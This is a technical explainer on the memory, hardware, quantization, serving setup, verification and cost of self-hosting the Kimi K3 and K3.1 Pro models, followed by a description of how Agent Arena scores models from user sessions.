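Both figures differ from the size of the files Moonshot published. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), puts K3's weight files at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB) and reports that K3.1 Pro has "the same 1.56 TB checkpoint" (saved set of weights). One would expect the same size because Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, which changes the values of the weights but hardly their number.

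*Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* gives a more exact count of 2.78 trillion weights for K3, so the files use about 4.5 bits per weight. Part of the excess over 4 bits comes from the number format, MXFP4, which stores weights in groups of 32. Each group has an 8-bit scaling factor, which the software multiplies by the stored numbers to recover their real size. This adds a quarter of a bit per weight. The rest comes from the parts of the model outside the experts, which Moonshot keeps at 16 bits, according to Unsloth.

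| Part of the model | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the router | 2.72 trillion | 4.25 | 1,446 GB |
| Everything else | 57 billion | 16 | 115 GB |
| Total | 2.78 trillion | about 4.5 | 1,561 GB |

The total matches the published size almost exactly, though partly by luck, because 2.78 trillion is itself a rounded number.

Two labels can mislead someone checking the model's size. Moonshot's repository page tags K3.1 Pro as "8-bit precision", which would suggest 2.8 TB. The tag probably reflects how the files pack two 4-bit numbers into each 8-bit unit. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on a 2,304 GB server, which could not have held a 2.8 TB model. Windows counts in binary units but labels them TB, so it would show the 1.56 TB of files as 1.42 TB and seem to confirm the figure in the news reports.

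The 5.6 TB version does not seem to be available for download. Spheron describes Moonshot's release as 4-bit weights without a separate 16-bit original. Software can expand the 4-bit numbers to 16 bits, which some kinds of fine-tuning need, but the result takes more space and does not restore the precision lost to rounding.

### Downloading and storing the files

The actual 1.56 TB takes nearly 35 hours to download at 100 Mbit/s and 3.5 hours at 1 Gbit/s, compared with 31 and 3.1 hours for 1.4 TB. These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout, which home connections seldom do. Spheron allows about 50 minutes to get K3 running on rented servers, most of it for the download, which implies more than 4 Gbit/s to each server.

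Spheron recommends at least 1.7 TB of free space on a fast solid-state disk. In a group of servers, each one needs its own copy of the files or access to a shared disk. Downloading a copy for each of four servers over one 1 Gbit/s connection would take about 14 hours, so an office with an ordinary connection can save time by downloading the files once and copying them over its local network.

Enough disk space is easier to get than enough GPU memory, but a GPU works quickly only on weights in its own memory. A B300 reads its memory at about 8 TB per second, while a good solid-state disk reads at about 7 GB per second, roughly a thousandth of that speed.

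### Why all the experts have to be in memory

Only 104 billion weights take part in producing any one token. The others could stay on disk until needed, but the model would soon need most of them. In each layer, the router picks 16 of 896 experts per token. If it chose evenly and independently, 100 tokens would use about 83% of a layer's experts, and 256 tokens would use 99%.

Real text uses the experts less evenly, because neighbouring tokens tend to share some of them. But Moonshot trained the router to spread the work, and a server usually handles many people's requests together. On the same assumption, a single step that generates the next token for each of 64 requests would use about 68% of the experts in every layer.

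### The key-value cache

Memory must hold the key-value cache as well as the weights. To produce each new token, the attention layers use information about the earlier ones. Recomputing that information each time would be very slow, so the model stores it in the cache for every token it reads or writes. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows with the length of the text.

K3's configuration allows an estimate of the cache's size. Only 24 of the 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation, and each compresses a token's record into 512 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that makes 24 × 512 × 2 = 24,576 bytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 2.5 GB, and one that fills the context window of 1,048,576 tokens takes about 26 GB. Storing the cache at 8 bits per number halves these figures. NVIDIA's deployment guide for K3 uses 16 bits on its H200 chips and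 8 bits on the newer GB200. The 26 GB figure is probably a slight underestimate for K3.1 Pro, because the indexer in each sparse attention layer also has to keep some information about every token.

With K3's dimensions, the fixed-size summaries in the other 69 layers take up roughly 0.2 GB per conversation at 16 bits per number, or 0.4 GB at 32 bits. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a consistent estimate, with one layer's summary about as large as the cache for a few thousand tokens in a layer with a growing cache. If all 93 layers kept a growing cache, a full context would take about 100 GB instead of 26 GB.

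The model overwrites its summaries as it goes, so vLLM saves copies at intervals to avoid reprocessing the opening when a user returns to a long text. At one copy about every 32,000 tokens, the copies for a full context would add between 7 and 14 GB.

The way the software divides the work among GPUs affects memory use even more. A common method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a slice of every layer's weights. Every slice of an attention layer uses the whole compressed cache, so each GPU has to hold a full copy. On eight GPUs, the 26 GB conversation then takes up about 206 GB. The alternative is to give each GPU a different stretch of the text.

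中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026), an article promoting a tool for managing GPU servers, gives some idea of the difference. The testers ran K3 on one server with eight B300s and sent it ten requests at once. They set SGLang to divide the text eight ways and left it undivided in vLLM. When the inputs grew from 64,000 to 200,000 tokens, writing speed fell by a factor of 3.3 in vLLM and 1.25 in SGLang. The article attributes the gap mainly to the division of the text, but notes that the two programs also differed in other settings. K3.1 Pro's sparse attention should reduce the effect on speed, but not the size of the cache.

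### Which servers can hold the model

AI servers commonly have eight GPUs. The last column below shows how much GPU memory is left on such a server after loading one copy of the weights, before the software uses any for its own operations.

| GPU | Memory per GPU | Memory per 8-GPU server | Servers needed | Left after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 4 | 999 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 2 | 695 GB |
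| B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 2 | 1,511 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1 | 743 GB |

The difference between 1.4 and 1.56 TB matters most for the B200 server. It is 25 GB short of the 1.56 TB the model actually needs, but would have 136 GB to spare if the model needed only 1.4 TB. Spheron warns that the resulting error appears only after most of the weights have loaded. vLLM therefore lists a minimum of 16 B200s.

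Whether the model fits on 16 B200s depends on how its weights are divided. Spheron suggests spreading the experts over all 16 GPUs and keeping a full copy of the other weights on each, so that each GPU processes its own requests through that part of the model. Each GPU would then need 115 GB for the non-expert weights and 90 GB for its experts. The total of 205 GB is more than a B200 has. Splitting all the weights 16 ways, as NVIDIA does for K3 on the similar GB200, would take about 98 GB per GPU.

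The set-up Spheron takes from SGLang uses four H100 servers, although three have 1,920 GB between them, which looks like enough. The weights occupy about 59.6 GB on each of the 32 GPUs, or 1,908 GB altogether, which is more than one copy of the model needs. Spheron says this is because every GPU keeps a full copy of the non-expert parts, but those parts take up 115 GB and each GPU has only 80 GB. The figures fit much better if each server keeps one copy, divided among its eight GPUs, which would put about 14 GB of that copy and 45 GB of experts on each GPU.

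The same arrangement on three servers would put about 75 GB of weights on each GPU and leave almost no memory for running the model. Even with four servers, Spheron finds that only about 3.6 GB per GPU is left for the growing cache. If each GPU has to hold a full copy of the cache, 3.6 GB is enough for about 146,000 tokens, a seventh of the context window. The 999 GB in the table is therefore a very poor guide to how much text this set-up can handle.

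Two H200 servers leave more spare memory. vLLM's recipe for K3 lists this hardware as verified and lets the software use 95% of the memory, or about 134 GB per GPU. With the weights split across 16 GPUs, about 36 GB per GPU remains for the cache and temporary results. If every GPU keeps its own copy of the cache, this is enough for one conversation at the full million tokens, but not two. NVIDIA's guide uses four H200 servers for K3.

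The B300 is the only one of these chips for which a single server is enough. vLLM recommends either eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X as the easiest way to run K3, and Dell lists only its B300 server as compatible. vLLM also writes that the model "can barely fit" on one B300 server. The server has 743 GB left over, but that is only 93 GB per GPU, and a 95% limit on memory use cuts it to 78 GB. If each GPU keeps a full copy of the cache, this holds two or three conversations of maximum length. Dividing the text among the GPUs would allow roughly eight times as many.

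Tests on real servers suggest leaving some memory free. In the trial that 中华网 describes, the 95% setting allowed more cache than the memory could hold, and the software ran out of memory while running. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro itself on one B300 server with 64 requests at once, but the program would not start until Spheron capped simultaneous requests at 256. The fixed-size summaries may be the reason, since software often reserves space for the maximum number of requests it might handle.

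Moonshot recommends a system of 64 or more accelerators for K3, which is much more than any of these minimums. That suits a company serving many customers, because it needs memory for their caches and must reply at a reasonable speed. A hospital or laboratory with a few users can load the model on a smaller system.

### Running it on desktop machines

K3 could in principle run across many small computers. 爱范儿 (2026), in *K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用*, calculates that holding K3's weights would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each, plus a few more for the operating systems and the cache. The connections between them would also be far slower than those inside a GPU server. Most people who remember running DeepSeek's R1 on a single machine in 2025 were using much smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had released alongside the full one. Moonshot did not publish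 a comparable set of small models with K3.

A single desktop computer can instead leave the weights on its disk and read the ones it needs for each token. At 4 bits each, 104 billion active weights take up 52 GB. A disk that reads 7 GB per second would take about 7.4 seconds per token, so an answer of 500 tokens, perhaps 375 words, would take about an hour.

That sum wrongly treats all the active weights as 4-bit. In the published files, the active non-expert weights take about 111 GB and the 16 chosen experts per layer about 26 GB, so reading both from disk would take nearly 20 seconds per token. The non-expert weights are the same for every token, so a machine with, say, 192 GB of memory could keep them there and read only the experts from disk, cutting the time to about 3.7 seconds per token.

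Even this is too slow for most purposes. K3 always produces reasoning before its answer, and 5,000 tokens at that speed would take five hours. Processing the prompt adds more delay. A few hundred tokens of input use nearly all the experts, so the machine has to read about 1.45 TB for each batch of input, which takes about three and a half minutes. Someone with a list of questions and no deadline might accept this, but it would be unworkable for an agent that has to act, wait and read the results many times.

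### Smaller versions and what they lose

Other people have compressed K3 further. The original already uses 4 bits for nearly all its weights, so a file labelled "4-bit" is not necessarily smaller. Unsloth's Q4 version is 1,510 GB, only 50 GB less than its lossless one, because it mainly shrinks parts outside the experts. It would fit on one B200 server, but with only about 3 GB left on each GPU, which is too little for practical use.

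Real savings require fewer than 4 bits for the experts. Unsloth's measurements are the most detailed:

| Size | Average bits per weight | Memory needed | Same first choice as the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 610 GB | 78.9% | 2.58 |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 665 GB | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 726 GB | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 880 GB | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 1.6 TB | lossless | 1.46 |

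Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a test text, and lower is better. Its inverse is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the actual next token. That average is about 69% for the original, 58% for the 861 GB version, and 39% for the 594 GB version.

Unsloth recommends the smallest version as a good balance of size and quality. That assessment seems too favorable for serious work. A different first choice of word is often harmless because two words may work equally well, but a few wrong tokens can spoil code or a long agent task. The measurements compare predictions on text, not completed tasks, so they don't show how often that happens. The 861 GB version loses much less quality and fits on a single server with eight H200s, leaving about 267 GB free. The 594 GB version mainly suits people with less memory. Unsloth says it can run on a Mac Studio connected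 to another device with 128 GB, or on NVIDIA's DGX Station, a large desktop computer.

Size is a poor guide to quality among these files. Unsloth measured a perplexity (lower is better) of 54.6 for another group's 619 GB version, about 21 times that of Unsloth's own smaller file, and 96 for a 725 GB version. Unsloth has an interest in this comparison, but the choice of test text alone is unlikely to explain such large differences. Unsloth credits its better results to using sample text to identify the weights that matter most and giving those weights more bits.

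Several other versions show how much room there is for different choices:

- *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026) reduces the experts to about 2.6 bits, for a total of 865 GiB, or 929 GB. It handles text only and did not use sample text to guide the compression, so it is larger than Unsloth's 861 GB version without an obvious advantage in quality.
- *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is an experiment with unevenly spaced number values fitted to each group of weights. Most of its groups have 512 weights instead of 32, which leaves far fewer scaling factors to store.
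- qtum, in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, offers two compressed versions and reports running both on one server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory. That memory is slower than the GPUs' own but much faster than a disk.
- *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a separate project despite the name, only repackages the weights for other software. It remains at about 1.56 TB, and its makers provide checksums so that users can confirm the files are intact.

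All these measurements are for K3. The same methods should produce K3.1 Pro files of nearly the same size, but the loss of quality could differ, because further training changed the weights and rounding may affect the new indexers differently. Tests on passages of 2,048 tokens or fewer would not reveal indexer errors, because the indexers leave nothing out at that length. To judge a compressed K3.1 Pro for long documents, users need to find or run a comparison with the original on texts as long as their own.

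## Running the model and checking the copy

Besides enough memory, running K3.1 Pro requires intact files, software that supports its new attention layers, and settings that match how Moonshot trained it. Mistakes with files or software often stop the program with an error. With the wrong settings, the model can chat normally but do agent work badly, so it is worth comparing a new copy with Moonshot's own service before relying on it.

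### Checking the files and the code

The repository under Moonshot's own account is the safest source. Hugging Face identifies each version of a repository by a commit hash. Downloading by that hash avoids mixing files from two versions if Moonshot changes the repository during the download. vLLM advises using the same version on all servers when several share the work.

Hugging Face also displays a SHA-256 checksum for each large file, a 64-character code computed from the file's contents. Users can compute the checksum of their own copy and download the file again if it doesn't match. An incomplete file usually fails to load, because Safetensors files include the expected length of their data. A file of the right length with a few damaged numbers loads without an error, and only the checksum reveals the damage. Users can also safely download from a faster mirror if the checksums match those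 on Hugging Face.

The `trust_remote_code` option lets Moonshot's custom code run with the same permissions as the person who starts the program, and it doesn't inspect or restrict that code. A programmer should first read the Python files, looking for network connections, operating system commands, and access to files outside the model's folder. Running the server in a container (an isolated software environment) without internet access or stored passwords limits the harm from anything the programmer missed. The review applies only to the commit the programmer read.

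vLLM and SGLang have their own code for the main calculations of models they support, so they may need little of Moonshot's. vLLM's commands for K3 still turn the option on. A cautious user can try without it first, since the software normally stops and names the option if it needs it.

### Choosing the software and splitting the model

vLLM is the better first choice for K3.1 Pro. vLLM announced support from the day of the weights' release, including the sparse attention and a cache that stores its main entries in 8 or 4 bits per number. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support*, a list of models the project supported from their first day, still had K3 but not K3.1 Pro on 25 November. SGLang may run the model anyway, but users would have less to go on.

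vLLM's announcement is one sentence long and has no version number or settings. vLLM's recipe for K3 requires version 0.27.1 or later, and the project's ready-made container for that model needs an NVIDIA driver from the 580 series or newer. Those are unlikely to be enough for K3.1 Pro, because the July software predates its attention layers. A build from 4 November or later is a safer choice.

*Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes a memory bug that stopped vLLM from loading K3's weights on hardware that vLLM lists as verified for the model. The user loaded them with SGLang instead. The weights took up 102.75 GB per GPU, about 5 GB more than an even split, which left less room for the cache.

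The simplest arrangement on a single server is tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across all eight GPUs. The GPUs exchange results in every layer, which works well over the fast links inside a server but can be slow between servers. Pipeline parallelism gives each server a different group of layers, so servers only exchange results where one group ends and the next begins. This works better on a slow network, but each token has to go through the servers in turn. NVIDIA's layout for four H200 servers combines the two, dividing the layers among the servers and splitting each layer across the eight GPUs within a server. vLLM instead splits every layer across all 16 GPUs of two such servers.

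A first attempt on one B300 server, adapted from vLLM's K3 settings, might look like this:

```
vllm serve /models/Kimi-K3.1-Pro \
  --trust-remote-code \
  --tensor-parallel-size 8 \
  --max-model-len 131072 \
  --max-num-seqs 64 \
  --reasoning-parser kimi_k3 \
  --tool-call-parser kimi_k3 \
  --enable-auto-tool-choice
```

The two parsers separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from the rest of its output. The parsers for K3.1 Pro may have different names, which vLLM's current list would show. When the GPU rental company Hyperstack ran K3 on four H100 servers, the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the containers started. A much longer wait with no progress in the logs suggests that the servers are failing to communicate.

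### Context length, reasoning effort and a first request

The `--max-model-len` setting in the command limits a conversation to 131,072 tokens, an eighth of the maximum. That is plenty for most documents, but long agent sessions may need the full million. The lower limit makes the server more likely to start, because vLLM won't start if the cache can't hold one conversation of the chosen length. The server rejects requests that exceed the limit.

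Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model writes before answering. Higher effort helps with difficult tasks but takes more time and tokens. The level names could cause errors. SGLang's October code added "medium" to K3's three levels, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists only low, medium and max for the new model. K3's default is max, according to Moonshot AI. Some software ignores unrecognised values, so it is best to send the same question at each level and check that the amount of reasoning changes.

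The output token limit has to cover both the reasoning and the answer. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to an earlier Moonshot model, warns that 4,096 tokens can run out before the model reaches an answer, and recommends at least 32,768.

vLLM suggests "What is 17 + 25?" as a first request, at low effort. Getting 42 back shows that the whole chain works, which a server's automatic health check does not. Further requests should cover an image, a tool call, and a prompt about as long as the longest one expected in use, because some faults appear only above a certain length. Common problems include:

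| What the user sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Out-of-memory error while loading | Too little GPU memory, or a layout that puts full copies of some parts on every GPU |
| Start-up hangs without an error | A network fault, or one GPU ran out of memory and the others are waiting for it |
| The reply ends during the reasoning | The output limit is too low |
| Text works but images fail | Someone copied `--language-model-only` from one of vLLM's K3 commands |
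| The text of a tool call appears in the chat | A missing or unsuitable tool-call parser |
| Nonsense without an error | Damaged weights or conflicting settings |

vLLM documents a case of conflicting settings on AMD chips. Two parts of the software can disagree about the arrangement of the experts' weights and corrupt the output without reporting an error.

### Why tool calls fail when chat looks normal

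Small errors matter more in a tool call than in ordinary prose. The model has to produce the right markers, the exact name of the tool, and arguments in the required format, usually JSON. A missing bracket or a misspelled field can make the call useless. Suppose a compressed model gets each token of a call right 99.9% of the time. A call of 100 tokens then succeeds about 90% of the time, but a task with 30 such calls has only a 5% chance of finishing without a faulty one. An agent can retry, but each retry takes time and may repeat an action that has already taken effect.

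Misconfiguration can cause the same problem in a perfect copy of the weights. A chat template converts the conversation and the list of available tools into the text format the model learned in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging K2's tool calls, identifies outdated templates as one cause of failure. A model with a slightly wrong template can often still answer a simple question, but it may fail to use its tools or may write calls in a format the parser can't read.

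Another common mistake is dropping the model's reasoning from earlier messages, which many chat programs do to save space. Moonshot tells K3 developers to send the model's complete previous message back unchanged, including its reasoning. Dropping the reasoning doesn't affect a single question, but it makes an agent lose the plan it was following after every tool call.

According to vLLM, even a correctly set up K3 sometimes produces tool calls that its own parser can't read. vLLM recommends checking each call against the tool's required format and asking again if it fails. K3.1 Pro may produce fewer unreadable calls, but the check is easy enough to keep.

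### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot developed tests for finding such faults at companies that host its models. The first version, the K2 Vendor Verifier, focused on tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents an adapted version, which sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the results with those from the official API. The two main measures in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* are how closely the host's copy agrees with the official model on when to call a tool and how often the copy's calls have the correct format. A copy could do well on format by making very few calls, so users need both measures.

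The later Kimi Vendor Verifier is broader. Clauday's *Moonshot ships KVV*, a short article on a small AI news site, lists six checks:

- whether the host enforces the required settings
- OCRBench, a quick test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, which uses harder questions with images to reveal faults in how the host prepares them
- AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems that require long output
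- the tool-call test from the first version
- SWE-bench, in which the model repairs faults in real software

Moonshot built it after users reported strange benchmark results for K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from late 2025. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the cases to wrong sampling settings, which govern how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. The company responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in its own API. (Temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones.) Moonshot then found a stark difference between a third-party API and its own on another benchmark. It tested various hosts and concluded that such differences were widespread.

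Moonshot competes with these hosts and has an interest in that conclusion, but it published the first verifier as open source, so a host that disagrees can run the test itself. vLLM's debugging work also shows that engineers can use the tool-call test to find real faults.

The verifier's documented runs cover K2 models up to K2.6, and no reference results for K3.1 Pro have been found. Its prompts should still be useful with the new model, but K2's scores would be the wrong standard. Users would need to run the same prompts through Moonshot's K3.1 Pro API to get a baseline.

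### Comparing a copy with Moonshot's service

The test should use the same prompts, tool definitions, effort level and output limit for the local server and Moonshot's API. Moonshot fixes K3's temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95, and the local server should use the same values unless the K3.1 Pro documentation gives others. vLLM's sample request uses a temperature of 0.6, which is fine for checking that the server works but not for this test. Moonshot's K3 API doesn't accept public web addresses for images, so the test should send the image data itself to both.

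Because sampling is random, the two copies' answers will usually differ in wording, so the useful comparison is between their rates of correct answers, tool calls and valid formats. If both copies solve about 80% of 500 independent tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A gap of 3 points is therefore weak evidence of a fault, while a gap of 10 points is strong evidence. Detecting a difference of 2 or 3 points would take several thousand tasks.

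Failed requests can distort the result. SGLang reports 82.2% for K2.6 on MMMU Pro, but the run completed only 1,481 of the 1,730 questions. Counting the other 249 as wrong would lower the score to about 70%. A fair comparison has to treat unfinished questions the same way for both copies.

If a compressed copy does worse than expected, testing Moonshot's original files on the same software can help find the cause. If the problem disappears, that suggests the compression caused it; otherwise, the cause is probably the settings or software. Comparing the copy with Moonshot's published scores is less precise. Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, but a local result also depends on the agent software used with the model and the time and computing power each task gets.

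### What each way of using the model costs

Agents resend the conversation so far to the model at every step, so most of their input is text the host has recently processed. Hosts charge much less for this cached input. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price table from launch day, lists Moonshot's price as $0.20 per million cached tokens, a tenth of its normal input price.

The cloud company Modal says a typical coding session uses 3 million input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 75,000 output tokens. At Moonshot's prices, the uncached input costs $0.30, the cached input $0.57 and the output $0.75, for a total of $1.62. Modal charges the same for K3.1 Pro.

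| Way of using K3.1 Pro | Price per million tokens (input / cached / output) | One coding session |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, standard | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | $1.62 |
| Moonshot, Highspeed | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $2.67 |
| Modal | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | $1.62 |
| 32 rented H100s | $64 an hour | $15.36 at 100 sessions a day |

The rental price is what Hyperstack charged in July for the four servers it used to run K3. Renting them for a 730-hour month costs $46,720, whether or not anyone uses the model. The same money would buy about 28,800 API sessions, or roughly 950 a day. For renting to be cheaper, a company would need more than about 190 developers, each running five sessions a day, including weekends.

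They would also have to be fast enough. That many sessions means 2.2 billion output tokens a month, an average of about 820 per second, so each GPU would have to produce 26 per second to break even. The user with 16 H200s measured about 147 tokens per second with 54 requests at once, or 9 per GPU, although the system had not reached its limit. SGLang reports 2,808 tokens per second per GPU for K3 in a carefully optimised set-up. That is well above break-even even if the figure includes all input tokens, cached ones too, which would raise the break-even rate to about 1,050. So an expert host could make money at these prices, but a company that copies a basic recipe might not.

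Memory is another obstacle for the H100s. If a session lasts half an hour, 950 sessions a day means about 20 at once on average, and more in working hours. Splitting the weights across 32 GPUs leaves at most 31 GB free on each. If every GPU keeps a full copy of the cache at 16 bits per number, that is enough for about a dozen conversations of 100,000 tokens. An 8-bit cache would double this but still leave little room for busy periods. The calculation also omits the cost of staff to keep the servers running, which makes renting look cheaper than it is, and Moonshot's charge for writing text to its cache, which does the same for the API.

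For work that can wait, such as classifying a large archive, self-hosting has to beat an even lower price. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists batch requests, which don't get an immediate reply, at 60% of the standard price. To break even on such work, the rented machines would have to process two-thirds more than they would need to at the standard price.

K3.1 Pro is likely to write a lot however people use it. It produced 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. Moonshot's API delivered about 77 tokens per second in the same tests.

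Third-party hosts vary widely in speed, availability and price. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared 26 hosts of the earlier model on 5 October. Relace generated 150 tokens per second but was available only 90.1% of the time, while InferenceNet was available 99.8% of the time but generated 7 tokens per second and took almost a minute to start. A host with a low input price can still cost more overall. Wafer charged $0.70 per million input tokens, less than a quarter of Moonshot's price for K3, but charged more than Moonshot for cached input. Modal's coding session would cost about $2.51 at Wafer, compared with $2.43 at Modal. Some hosts don't disclose the number format they use, so a buyer should ask about it and run the tool-call tests before making a large commitment.

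### Reasons to self-host anyway

A hospital or law firm that runs the weights on its own machines keeps its documents in-house, as long as the agent's tools don't send them elsewhere. Rented machines offer less protection because the rental company controls the hardware. A third-party host still receives the data, but the customer can choose one in a suitable country and negotiate how long it keeps records.

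A downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro doesn't change, and a company can keep using it if Moonshot retires the hosted version. Moonshot stopped offering its K2 models to new API users on 31 October and plans to retire them all by the end of December. Companies that rely on Moonshot's hosted K2 have to move to another model and test their products again, while those that run the weights themselves can carry on. To keep results reproducible, a company running the weights also needs to save the serving software, chat template and settings, since an update to any of these can change how the model behaves.

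## How Agent Arena turns user sessions into a ranking

Agent Arena ranks models by how well they do on users' own work. Users bring tasks to Arena's website, and the company assigns each session a model at random. It then scores the users' reactions and the model's errors, and compares each model with the average model. Arena added K3.1 Pro to the leaderboard on 24 October, the day after the model's launch.

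### From a task to a recorded session

The user types a request in Agent Mode, such as building a website or finding a bug in a program, and can attach files or connect a code repository. Arena picks the orchestrator, the main model that plans the work and chooses which tools to call. Its tools include web search, image generation, file editing and an isolated computer where it can run commands. Arena (2026) says in its help pages that the same model normally stays for the whole session and that users don't learn its name, even afterwards. A developer's reputation therefore has little chance to influence the scores.

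Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week when it introduced the leaderboard in June. Writing and debugging code made up about 26% of them, and looking things up another 11%. In 41% of sessions the model used bash, a program for controlling a computer through typed commands. 8% of sessions ended with at least a million tokens of input.

Arena records messages, tool calls and errors, and offers approve and disapprove buttons at every turn. It uses this record to determine an outcome for each of several signals, such as whether the user confirmed that the task succeeded.

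### The formula and what random assignment adds

On each signal, a model's score is its mean outcome minus the mean over an equal mix of all models. Arena estimates it as follows:

```
score of model m =   sum of w × Y over m's sessions
                     ------------------------------
                       sum of w over m's sessions

                 −   sum of w × Y over all sessions
                     ------------------------------
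                       sum of w over all sessions
```

Y is the outcome of one session, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weight w is the share of sessions the model would get in an equal split, divided by the probability that Arena assigned it. Suppose there are three models, and Arena gives one half the sessions and the others a quarter each. Sessions with the first model get a weight of 2/3 and the rest get 4/3, so all three models count equally in the average.

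Arena calculates a score for each signal and takes the plain average of these scores, which it calls net improvement. It gives recent sessions more weight than old ones. The June description doesn't include the rate at which a session's weight falls, but if the weight halved every 30 days, a 60-day-old session would count a quarter as much as one from today.

Random assignment lets Arena treat the score as an effect of the model. If users chose their own models, people with the hardest problems might pick the strongest one and make it look worse than it is. When Arena assigns models at random, each gets roughly the same mix of easy and hard tasks and of patient and impatient users over many sessions. Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason. A score of +10 on confirmed success then means that using a model instead of one drawn at random from the board raises the success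 rate by about 10 percentage points for Arena's users and tools.

Chance still produces some differences, so Arena publishes a 95% interval with each estimate, equal to the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a success rate near 50%, the interval is about 3 points either way with 1,000 equally weighted sessions and about 1 point with 10,000. The interval doesn't account for mistakes in deciding what counts as a success.

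Random assignment also makes models comparable only over the period when they were all available. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, users could connect Gmail, Google Drive and other services to Agent Mode from 27 October. Nearly all of K3.1 Pro's sessions came after that change, while older models had months of earlier sessions. If the new connections brought in harder tasks, K3.1 Pro would look slightly worse than it is. Weighting recent sessions more heavily reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

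A smaller complication is that Arena sometimes switches models during a session when a response seems likely to fail and leave the session unusable. If Arena credits the whole session to the first model, the replacement's work may raise that model's score. If Arena discards such sessions, the first model's record omits some of its worst cases. Arena's help pages mention the switching but don't explain how Arena scores these sessions.

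### Why a score can fall when the model has not changed

Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of their sessions. The average is 50%, so they score +10, 0 and −10. A fourth model then joins and succeeds in 70%, which raises the average to 55%.

| Model | Success rate | Score among three models | Score among four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +10 | +5 |
| B | 50% | 0 | −5 |
| C | 40% | −10 | −15 |
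| D | 70% | not yet on the board | +15 |

A, B and C each lose five points although they work as well as before. In general, adding a model that is d points better than the average of the n existing models lowers each of their scores by d/(n + 1).

The effect is smaller when the board has more models. Arena (2026) listed 49 models on 13 August, so a new model 12 points above average would have lowered the others' scores by about 0.24 points. A very weak model raises the others' scores. On the first board in June, which had 18 models, Grok 4.3 scored −25.1%. Without it, the other 17 would each have scored about 1.5 points lower.

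Adding a new model shifts all the existing models' scores by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But one model's score from June isn't comparable with another's from November, and a falling score isn't evidence that a model has got worse.

### The five signals in early November

When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, net improvement combined five signals:

| Signal | What Arena measured |
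|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click for a task was approve or disapprove |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether the user's messages about a task contained more explicit praise than explicit complaint |
| Steerability | How well the model's turns satisfied the user, including turns that needed no correction |
| Bash reliability | How often the model's commands failed through its own mistake |
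| Tool hallucination | Whether the model called a tool that doesn't exist |

The last signal also penalised malformed tool calls and reasoning text that leaked into tool names. An unsuitable chat template or parser can cause both, so this signal may partly have measured how well Arena or its suppliers set up each model.

Two of the five definitions were only weeks old. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that it changed steerability on 30 September. Until then, the signal had measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Arena concluded that this favoured error-prone models, which users corrected often, and gave no credit for avoiding mistakes. If users correct one model twice in 100 turns and it fixes one mistake, while they correct another 20 times in 100 turns and it fixes 16, the old method scores them 50% and 80%, although the first leaves one mistake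 unfixed and the second leaves four. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge, and repeated corrections count more heavily than a single one that the model resolves at once.

On 12 October Arena made a similar change to bash recovery and renamed it bash reliability. The old score counted the turns a model took to run a working command after an error. It ignored sessions without errors, and it counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure. The new score measures failures per command, so a session without failures now improves the model's score.

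Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its earlier rules flagged correct tests as errors. They did the same with empty searches, because a search that finds nothing commonly returns the same kind of code as a fault. They also missed errors in piped commands, where one program passes its output to the next and a success at the end can hide a failure at the start. A language model now assesses each command's purpose, its result, the cause of any error, and whether the model being tested fixed the error within the same command.

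Both changes brought the signals closer to what random assignment can support. Arena assigns models to whole sessions at random, but it can't randomise which sessions contain a mistake. A strong model may make mistakes only on its hardest tasks, so comparing recoveries alone would compare its recoveries on hard tasks with weaker models' recoveries on easier ones. Bash reliability still has some of this problem, because whether and how often a session uses bash depends on the model.

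### What changed on 18 November

Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index on 18 November, two weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The index averages four signals instead of five. It drops tool hallucination and renames confirmed success "task completion".

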